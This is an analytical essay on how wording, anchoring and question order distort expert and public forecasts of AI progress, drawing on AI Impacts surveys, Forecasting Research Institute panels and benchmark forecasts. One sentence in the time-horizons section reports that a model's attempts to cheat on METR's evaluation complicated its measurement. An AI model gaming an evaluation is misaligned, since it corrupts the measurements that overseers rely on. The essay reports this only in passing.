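A much larger gap appears when the question is about jobs. Some of the researchers forecast "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They expect it to come decades later than HLMI. But an occupation is arguably just a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

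| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the survey team still finds the size of the gap hard to explain.

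As with the fixed-years effect, the gap appears in the raw answers. Adamczewski reports that when the 2023 survey asked for a probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. When it asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the medians were 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for full automation. But the date of 2116 reflects few respondents' opinions. In the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with a probability of full automation near 0% and another near 100%. The average crosses 50% in 2116 because it combines these two groups.

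AI Impacts assigned these questions at random too, so something about them causes the gap. But the two sets differ in several ways, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know which difference matters.

One possible explanation is an order effect. Before the question on full automation, respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs, since that job is one of them. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt, and they might have given later dates if they had thought about the hardest task first.

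Another possibility is that respondents understand the words differently. They may think of a task as desk work and of an occupation as including physical work, so that fully automating an occupation would require better robots. The jobs they named as the last to be automated are weak evidence against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare, which includes plenty of manual work, came third with 56, but management and the arts were next. If respondents had seen robotics as the main obstacle, they would probably have named more manual jobs, such as plumber and electrician.

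Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what employers will let them do. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labour" sounds as if it refers to adoption. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so the misreading is evidently easy to make. It could also explain the two clusters, if some respondents followed the instruction and others didn't.

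Finally, only the HLMI questions included the assumption that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or another catastrophe to set science back could reasonably give a later date without that assumption. But this would explain most of a 69-year gap only if many respondents thought such a setback likely and noticed that the assumption was missing.

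An experiment could separate most of these explanations by independently varying whether the question refers to tasks or occupations, whether it includes the assumption about science, and whether respondents first give dates for single occupations and name the hardest one. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation, so a survey of the same size would have about 311 people for each of the eight versions. Each comparison would still use all respondents, since half would see the assumption, for example, and half would not. If the earlier questions cause the gap, it should shrink when both the tasks group and the occupations group answer them. Asking respondents afterwards whether they had pictured feasibility or adoption would test the remaining explanation.

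An easier check may be possible, since AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave dates for four tasks, picked at random from a list of 39, before they answered the HLMI question. If those who got harder tasks also gave later dates for HLMI, the examples must be influencing what people take "every task" to mean.

### Percentages, odds and the risk of extinction

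Wording can matter even more when the answer is a very small probability. For its report on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither AI experts nor superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave members of the same sample ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

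The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000. No reasonable set of beliefs is compatible with both, and the change is too large to be ordinary scatter. But the follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples people saw, so it can't show how much each contributed. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely might type "1" into a box marked with a percent sign, because everyday percentages mostly run from 1 to 99. The same person might think of a lottery when she sees "1 in X" and write a million. Or the examples may have acted as anchors. One of them was the chance that a random newborn becomes US president, 1 in 10 million, which is close to the median answer. To separate these explanations, the institute could show one group the same examples as percentages and ask another group for odds after showing it only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

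The result also doesn't show how much experts' answers would change. Grace and colleagues, who cite it as an extreme case, think expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. The tournament's experts gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 3%. Nobody has measured how they would answer in odds, but if their median fell by a factor of 1,000, a far smaller drop than the public's, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

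AI researchers do give inconsistent answers about extinction when the wording changes less drastically. In 2023, 1,321 of them gave an average probability of 16.2% that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A separate group of 661 gave an average probability of 19.4% that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and there was a gap in the same direction in the 2022 survey. Naming a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

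### The dispute over three scenarios for 2030

Researchers found all of these effects by trying a second wording. In November 2025 critics raised a similar concern about a question that had been asked with only one wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had given its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. On average, the experts predicted 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about half for moderate.

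In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard objected to the survey's scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a short song as good as a major label's. Some homes have robots that can load a dishwasher, though slowly. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and worried that panellists might anchor on it as the minimum and raise their forecasts. She wanted the slowest scenario to be one in which progress more or less stalls.

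Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow", since it would be the best match. He added that more scenarios would make the survey longer, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, pointed out that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them apparently didn't find it ambitious. Bouchard answered that if they had given it 95%, someone could just as easily have argued that the framing hadn't swayed them.

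She is right that answers to one version can't show what another version would have produced. But her own suspicion is untested too, because without a comparison group nobody knows whether the scenarios raised anyone's forecast. The slow scenario was also probably less ambitious than she thought, at least for software. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people more than five hours. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, and the scenario required professional reliability, but five years was a long time to get from there to eight hours. The household robots were a harder requirement, since Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable one until mid-2032.

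The institute could test the objection by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI makes little further progress. Murphy wrote that the panel's surveys already include some tests of framing and that the institute would publish more about them.

A separate criticism concerned what the answers meant. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panellists had predicted a share of votes. Bouchard raised this problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal set it out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The relation between the two quantities is

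expected share for a scenario = Σ P(f) · s(f)

where f is a possible future, P(f) its probability and s(f) the share of the panel that would choose the scenario in that future. The expected share equals the probability that the scenario is the best match if the panel would be unanimous in every future, but not in general. Suppose a panellist is certain that AI in 2030 will be a clear case of moderate progress, but expects 23% of her colleagues to exaggerate and call it rapid. She should answer 23% for rapid, though she thinks it has no chance of being the best description.

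Panellists may not have reported an expected share. Bouchard imagined someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological explosion before the end of 2030 and a 49% chance of almost no progress. That person could answer 51% for "rapid", which is the expected share, or 100%, which is the share in the likelier future. One of the panel's forecasters admitted in the discussion to misreading the result as a probability.

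Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities. He explained that asking about other panellists' views lets the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer, though he agreed to add the words "best matching". By early December the institute had also rewritten the result in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. According to the new text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This corrected a misinterpretation of the answers but did not settle whether the scenarios had influenced them.

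### Results that don't depend on one wording

Some changes of wording have little effect. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly varied their definition of AI safety research, and one version included an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The 1,329 respondents gave almost the same ratings of how much society should prioritise such research, whichever version they saw.

Even when wording affects the answers, surveys that use the same wording can still be usefully compared over time. If fixed-years questions make dates later by a similar amount in every survey, subtracting one survey's date from another's removes most of the effect. The median wait for HLMI fell from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and forecasts of full automation moved 66 years earlier over the same period. Researchers therefore came to expect faster progress whichever question they answered. The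 trend from 2016 to 2022 is less clear, because the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved 28 years later.

An answer that stays the same across surveys is harder to interpret. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30 years. AI researchers may have a settled opinion about this, or the question may tend to elicit 20% and 80% from people who have never thought about it.

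The respondents can also change while the wording stays the same. AI Impacts recruited from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The 2024 survey may have a problem that is harder to correct. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. If those researchers expect faster progress than others do, the survey's dates are later than the field as a whole expects.

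Another safeguard is to report the results for every wording. Adamczewski found that the HLMI dates receive far more attention than those for full automation, so readers often see only the earlier forecast. He combined the two into a single estimate, with a 50% chance by 2073, but recommends quoting a range rather than that single date, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. He used medians where Grace and colleagues used means, and has little confidence in that choice. If respondents understand tasks and occupations differently, 2073 is also a compromise between forecasts of two different events.

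People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In 2023, 15% of the fixed-probabilities group thought a 50% chance of HLMI was seven years away or less, and another 15% thought it was 50 years away or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of about seven, compared with a factor of two between the wordings. The wording therefore can't explain all the variation in answers, though the rest could come from passing guesses as easily as from considered forecasts. Asking the same researchers again a month later, before much news had arrived, would help to show which.

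## Whether forecasters anchor on the starting figure

People who write AI forecasting questions often include the latest score or revenue figure so that everyone starts from the same facts. This figure is relevant to the answer, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. When a quantity compounds, a correct forecast is proportional to the starting value. If a forecaster learns that a company's revenue is 36% higher than she thought, she should raise her forecast by 36%, or by more if the news suggests faster growth.

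The starting figure's influence on a forecast is a bias only if the figure is arbitrary, or if it is out of date and the forecaster could have corrected it but didn't. Evidence that forecasts follow the starting figure is therefore not enough to show bias. If a forecast starts from a good figure and still ends up too low, the forecaster may simply have underestimated the growth rate.

### Forecasts for five benchmarks

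The open survey about 2025 can help test for anchoring because its organisers gave current figures with the questions. The table uses Epoch AI's analysis of the answers. The last column shows the change the median respondent expected as a percentage of the actual change, both measured from the lower starting score where there are two. A forecast that stayed too close to the starting figure scores below 100%.

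| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Cybench takes its 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

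Respondents' forecasts fell short on Cybench and OSWorld, were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and overshot on SWE-bench Verified and, by much more, on public concern. If respondents habitually adjusted too little, their forecasts would have fallen well short in every row. In 2024, about 0.45% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Respondents expected this to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached about 0.6%, so they expected nearly nine times the actual rise. Epoch AI suspects that many of them just picked a round number.

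Respondents could also overlook a figure the survey gave them. The survey included estimates of the highest possible score on each RE-Bench problem, which average about 1.8, but some people forecast a score above that.

The Cybench forecast was low partly because the starting score was wrong. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's model o1. If respondents made their forecasts by adding 27 points to the score they saw, the correct score would have raised the median to 72% and halved the error. Respondents could hardly have known about a result that the organisers had missed, so this part of the error isn't a forecaster bias.

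### The revenue forecast

Respondents also predicted the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave starting figures of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. However, the survey's figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

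Suppose respondents multiplied the total they saw by the growth they expected over the year. The median forecast then implies growth by a factor of 3.4, compared with an actual factor of 4.75, and the error splits into two parts:

log₂(30.4/16) = log₂(6.4/4.7) + log₂(4.75/3.4)

0.93 ≈ 0.45 + 0.48

On this assumption, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the error, and a growth rate that was too low accounts for the rest. With the correct starting figure and the same growth factor, the median would have been about $21.8 billion.

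At least one respondent, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, later worked out that she must have multiplied the survey's figure by whatever factor seemed appropriate. It is less clear that the typical respondent did the same. Epoch AI found that many of the written explanations assumed growth of two to three times a year. From $4.7 billion, that gives at most $14.1 billion, which is less than the median forecast. From $6.4 billion, a factor of 2.5 gives exactly $16 billion. If the typical respondent already knew roughly what the companies were earning in December, the out-of-date figure explains none of the error. Only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, and most were vague, so the explanations don't show which figure the typical respondent started from.

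Forecasters may have anchored less on the total than on another number in the survey, OpenAI's projection that it would earn $11.6 billion in 2025. Someone who used that number for OpenAI and expected the other two companies' revenue to quadruple would also arrive at $16 billion. She would have adjusted too little, because the survey included a note that the projection implied a higher annualised figure by December.

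Anyone who relied on the August figure could have corrected it, because the survey gave its date and OpenAI's revenue for December 2023, which was $1.6 billion. Revenue had grown by a factor of 2.25 in eight months. At the same rate, it would have risen from $3.6 billion in August to $5.4 billion four months later, close to the actual $5.5 billion, and to $18.2 billion a year after that. Applying the same method to the survey's two figures for Anthropic gives $6.3 billion, for a total of about $24.5 billion without xAI. Forecasting that total would have removed about two thirds of the error.

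So respondents had the data to make a better forecast. But OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and a forecaster who gave those two months much weight would have expected slower growth.

Many respondents were also too confident about revenue. Of the 111 valid 80% ranges, only 57.7% contained the result, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks. Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring makes ranges too narrow, because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. Anchoring may have had that effect here, but all 111 ranges were for the same outcome, so the low share may only mean that revenue grew unusually fast in 2025.

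Forecasters on Metaculus answered the same question, and their estimate was $19.7 billion when only three people had taken part. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) gives $29.9 billion from 13 people. The 13-person estimate is close to the result, but the question stayed open until the end of 2025, so some forecasters may have seen newer revenue figures.

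### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and the organisers then updated some of the starting figures. This is the closest the survey comes to an experiment on anchoring. The AI Futures Project counts 138 people on the leaderboard who forecast before the announcement and 275 who forecast after.

On FrontierMath, Epoch AI puts the median forecast made before the announcement about 30 points too low and the median made afterwards about 10 points too high, which implies medians of roughly 10% and 50%. The overall median of 40% was very close to the result because it combined a group that was far too low with a larger group that was somewhat too high.

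A high number can correct low forecasts, as the value of 10! did for estimates of 8!, but here it seems to have made them too high, possibly because the new figure was itself too high. The 24% was the organisers' best guess from OpenAI's own tests, which they marked as unconfirmed. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured only about 19% for o3. Reducing a forecast of 50% in the same proportion gives 39%, close to the actual 40.7%.

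RE-Bench offers a partial check on whether respondents reacted to the new figures or to the news about o3. Binksmith and colleagues write that forecasts were generally more bullish after o3. If that includes the RE-Bench forecasts, the starting figure can't be the reason, because it only rose from 0.60 to 0.61. Either the news raised those forecasts or the later respondents were more bullish to begin with. Some of them may also have seen forecasts shared by well-known AI researchers, which could have acted as anchors.

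Binksmith and colleagues divided the answers at o3's announcement, but the survey data might allow a better comparison. The organisers updated the figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some people may have answered when o3 was already public but the old figures were still on the page. If those people gave lower forecasts than people who answered just after the update, the figures probably caused the difference, since both groups could have known about o3.

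On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI noticed that some people with lower forecasts had reasoned from the old score of 55% rather than o3's 71.7%. Some of them had probably answered before o3's score came out, in which case they made no mistake. The o3 score wasn't clearly the right starting figure either, because it counted the best of five attempts at each problem, while the survey accepted only single attempts. Under that rule, the best score at the end of December was 62%, so the old figure was 7 points too low and the new one almost 10 points too high. The low starting figure didn't keep the group's forecast down, since the median was still 7 points above the result.

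### Time horizons in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI time horizons. When the survey opened, METR's longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median predictions for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and 8.4 months were left in the year, so the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's original estimate of the trend, but *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from before the survey, had reported that newer models' horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months. Those estimates were for 50% horizons, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. Even a doubling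 time of four months would have produced a horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That left the median expert's forecast only 0.13 doublings above the record, with almost eight months to go.

The institute gives 1.5 hours as the baseline but doesn't say whether respondents saw it. They probably did, because the public's median was close to the experts' and few members of the public would know such a figure. The groups were much further apart on when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A shared starting figure would explain why the groups agreed about the amount but not about the date.

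The experts' answer of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon is also hard to square with their forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from there, it would pass eight hours around September 2027. Even a straight line through 1.5 and 3.4 hours passes eight in September 2028, so exponential growth bias can't account for the 2030 answer. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

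Other forecasters expected faster growth than the panel did. Bettors on Manifold's play-money market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below 4.5 months and a 5% chance to one above seven months.

That is also where Ajeya Cotra thinks she went wrong. In January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, starting from the record of roughly five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and that she chose a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. A month later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her guess to more than 100. Starting from 12 hours at her old growth rate would have given only about 45, so more than half of her revision (in doublings) came from expecting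 faster growth.

Cotra used a current figure and compounded it correctly. If she anchored on anything, it was the older growth rate, and the panel may have done the same. But giving weight to a trend that had lasted for years is reasonable, especially when the newest measurements are noisy. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The panel's starting figure was also bound to be slightly out of date. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and it typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. The best existing model may therefore already have been well past 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Respondents who followed AI closely could have allowed for this, but most of the public probably couldn't.

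The experts' forecast will almost certainly prove too low, but it is harder to say by how much. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In November it published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. A year-end value from those tasks would not be directly comparable with the panel's starting figure of 1.5 hours.

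### A direct test

These surveys didn't randomly assign respondents to different starting figures, so the answers can't show how much the figures mattered. The organisers of a revenue survey could easily run that experiment. They would give everyone the same background on OpenAI, including the $3.6 billion for August and an estimate of $5.4 billion for December. The question itself would then repeat the August figure for half the respondents and the December figure for the other half.

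Both groups would have the same information, so any difference between their forecasts would be an anchoring effect. People who just multiply the figure they are shown would give forecasts 50% higher in the December group, while people who pay attention to the dates would give the same forecast in either group.

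## Whether the order of factors changes AI forecasts

After choosing a starting figure, a forecaster has to estimate how much it will grow, and the growth often comes from several factors. Suppose she thinks that, over some period, companies will spend ten times as much on training a model, a dollar will buy four times as much computing, and better algorithms will make each unit of computing a hundred times as effective. The product of these factors is 4,000, whatever order she multiplies them in.

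If she estimates the product in her head, the order can matter, as it did for many of the people who estimated 8!. Suppose she multiplies the first two factors and then moves only 40% of the way from that result to the full product on a logarithmic scale, roughly as the students in 1973 may have done. She answers about 250 if algorithms come last, because the first two factors multiply to 40, and about 1,740 if the price of computing comes last, because they multiply to 1,000.

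A calculator fixes that, but forecasters also have to estimate the factors, and one estimate can affect the next. One team in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, quoted by Hadshar, expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to offset the growth of models after 2030, so that spending would level off or even fall. Someone who has just predicted rapid progress in algorithms may therefore give a lower figure for spending. A careful forecaster would allow for this connection in either order, but a hasty one might notice it in only one, so the order could change her forecast.

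### The belief-adjustment model

Forecasters also weigh arguments for and against fast progress. The best-known theory of how order affects this is Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992. A person starts with a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and revises it after each piece of evidence:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k · [s(x_k) − R]

S_(k−1) is her belief before the kth piece of evidence, x_k, and S_k is her belief after it. s(x_k) is how strong she thinks the evidence is, R is the point she compares it with, and w_k is the weight she gives it. When she is judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1. The weight then depends on what she already believes:

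w_k = β · (1 − S_(k−1)) for supporting evidence

w_k = α · S_(k−1) for contradicting evidence

Here α and β are the forecaster's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, and the anchor is her current belief. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same contradicting evidence has a greater impact when the anchor is larger.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to run a month-long software project by 2028. She then reads an encouraging report with a strength of +0.5 and a discouraging one with a strength of −0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α and β both be 1.

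| Order | After the first report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, then discouraging | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% |
| Discouraging, then encouraging | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% |

Suppose a forecaster reads an encouraging report and a discouraging one, and her final probability depends on which she read last. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would not produce this difference. If she starts at 50%, and the encouraging report is three times as likely to appear when the forecast is true and the discouraging one three times as likely when it is false, she should end at 50% in either order. Her probability should rise to 75% in between if she reads the encouraging report first, or fall to 25% if she reads the discouraging one first.

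The example needs conflicting evidence. If both reports were encouraging, each would close a fixed share of the gap between her belief and certainty, so she would end up with the same belief in either order.

It also assumes that she revises her belief after each report. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that if she gave only one answer, at the end, she would start from the first item and adjust once for everything else, which gives early evidence more weight. But they expected people to revise item by item anyway when the material is complex. In a long series, people may tire or become committed to their view, which again favours early evidence. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) sets out which evidence should dominate when items conflict.

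| Evidence | One judgement at the end | A judgement after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Early | Late |
| Short and complex | Late | Late |
| Long series | Shift towards early | Shift towards early |

### How well the predictions have held

The best-supported prediction is that people who judge a short series item by item give more weight to the later evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this effect for conflicting evidence. The effect was larger when the items were further apart, and it was significant even after training. Pietsch and Messier find generally similar results in research on accountants and auditors.

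The model predicts a shift towards early information in long series, but this prediction has less support. Pietsch and Messier cite three studies of non-professional investors in which late information dominated. They suggest that the items were too simple to tire the participants. That may be right, but a theory with several opposing forces can explain most results after the fact. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, had already described some of the earlier findings as mixed and noted that most studies examined one variable at a time.

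When people give a single judgement at the end, the results differ between tasks. In both experiments in *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers and then guessed the average. Early numbers influenced the guesses more than later ones, as the model predicts for simple material. But a recent experiment with complex material found no order effect, although the model predicts that late evidence will dominate in that case.

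In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Those who judged the evidence piece by piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defence's did. Order had no significant effect on those who judged only after each complete set. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second all at once, and order again made no significant difference.

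Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and if she were innocent. People in the piece-by-piece group generally revised their judgments about as much as Bayes' rule implied from their own answers. Since Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order, the order probably affected how strong people thought the evidence was more than how they combined it. If the same happens in AI forecasting, using a spreadsheet to combine the factors won't help much, because the order will already have affected the numbers the forecaster enters.

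Explaining a judgement may help more. Pietsch and Messier describe one audit experiment in which having to document the work eliminated the order effect, and another in which having to justify the judgement reduced it. Teams in the 2022 tournament wrote up the arguments behind their forecasts, so order may have affected them less than it would affect someone answering a survey alone.

### The best estimate before or after the range

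Organisers also choose the order in which forecasters give the parts of their answers. Some methods for consulting experts ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best estimate, partly to stop people anchoring on it.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this in three experiments with 550 people. They randomly assigned people to give their best estimate either before or after giving a range and rating their confidence in it. All the answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head.

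The order had no significant effect on accuracy in eight of nine tests. It also had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, although people who anchor on a best estimate should give narrower ranges when they state it first.

The average error was still smaller in all nine comparisons when the best estimate came last. Combining the experiments, Mandel and colleagues found a small benefit of 0.285 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.117 to 0.453. The error fell from about 22 percentage points to about 20. An organiser who needs a range anyway might as well ask for it first, but the benefit is too small to explain large misses. The experiments asked for percentages, which couldn't exceed 100, so they don't show how order affects forecasts of a quantity that might grow a thousandfold.

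### The factors in AI forecasts

The model in Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", multiplies the factors explicitly. It estimates when a developer could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, which she defined as software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. (The anchors in its name are biological estimates of how much computing this would take, such as the computing power of the human brain. They aren't anchors in the psychological sense.) The amount a developer can afford in year t is

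C(t) = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

and the model compares it with a range of possible requirements.

The tournament asked about all three factors, which allowed Hadshar to calculate the growth rates that the answers implied. For algorithmic efficiency, the superforecasters' answers implied growth of 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and the experts' 0.15 to 0.23. Epoch AI's range, from its own model of when transformative AI will arrive, was 0.35 to 0.75. Taking the midpoints for superforecasters and Epoch AI, 0.145 and 0.55, the difference over eight years is

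10^((0.55 − 0.145) × 8) ≈ 1,700

The figure isn't robust, though. Hadshar also gives Epoch AI's range as 0.21 to 0.65, and using the midpoint of that range reduces the difference to about 190 times. The two ranges also aren't equivalent, because Epoch AI's is an 80% interval and the tournament's runs from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th.

The tournament's question was also narrower. It covered only the reduction in computing needed for ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, while Epoch AI's rate covered language and vision. According to one team, efficiency on ImageNet had improved 44-fold in seven years, or by about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Extending that trend for eight years gives a figure about 330 times below Epoch AI's higher midpoint. Most of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, therefore comes from the choice of question and data. The superforecasters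 predicted less improvement than the ImageNet trend implied, but only by a factor of about five over eight years.

Some teams had reasons specific to the measure. They pointed out that the table of results was rarely updated and that researchers had stopped submitting entries, so the recorded efficiency might not change even if algorithms kept improving. That reasoning is sensible for a question about ImageNet, but it makes the answer a poor input for a model of AI in general.

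The forecasts of spending differed more clearly. The superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6.4% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. At the midpoints of these ranges, spending over eight years would double under the superforecasters' forecast and grow about 50-fold under Epoch AI's. This widens the gap between the products by another factor of 25. Hadshar found that spending growth affected the output of Epoch AI's model most, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

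One team wrote that its lower spending forecasts "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", while it based its higher ones on technology companies' budgets and the share of GDP that countries have spent on megaprojects. The order in which forecasters consider these figures could matter a great deal. A forecaster who starts from a $10 million project and works up may arrive at a much lower forecast than one who starts from a company's whole budget and works down, even if both eventually consider the same facts.

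### Forecasting the parts and forecasting the whole

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' growth forecasts into Cotra's model, the model gave about a 35% chance that the computing needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave transformative AI by 2070 a median probability of 3.8%. Putting their forecasts into Epoch AI's model also produced a higher probability than the survey did.

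| Probability of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their inputs in Cotra's model | 35% | not calculated |
| Their inputs in Epoch AI's model | 53% | 65% |
| Asked directly | 3.8% | 16% |

One possible explanation is that people judge parts and wholes differently. A forecaster can extend a past trend for each part, and a few more years of cheaper chips seems ordinary. She may then give the whole a low probability because it seems extraordinary, without checking that this is consistent with her forecasts for the parts. She may also underestimate how quickly several growing factors multiply, which would be exponential growth bias.

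The superforecasters may instead have disbelieved the model. Its estimate of how much computing transformative AI requires came from Cotra, not from them. Some teams doubted that more computing would be enough, or expected AI to need a further breakthrough. If we ignore routes to transformative AI that need less computing than the model assumes, the two superforecaster figures fit together when

P(transformative AI by 2070, if the computing is affordable) = 3.8 / 35 ≈ 11%

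An 11% chance is low, but someone who thinks computing is only one of several obstacles could reasonably give that estimate. Hadshar likewise warns that the model's output isn't the forecasters' overall view.

A third explanation, which probably accounts for much of the gap, is that the direct question and Cotra's model were about different events. The survey defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous peak. Cotra's model only estimates when enough computing will be affordable. A superforecaster could expect very capable AI and still doubt that the economy will ever grow that fast.

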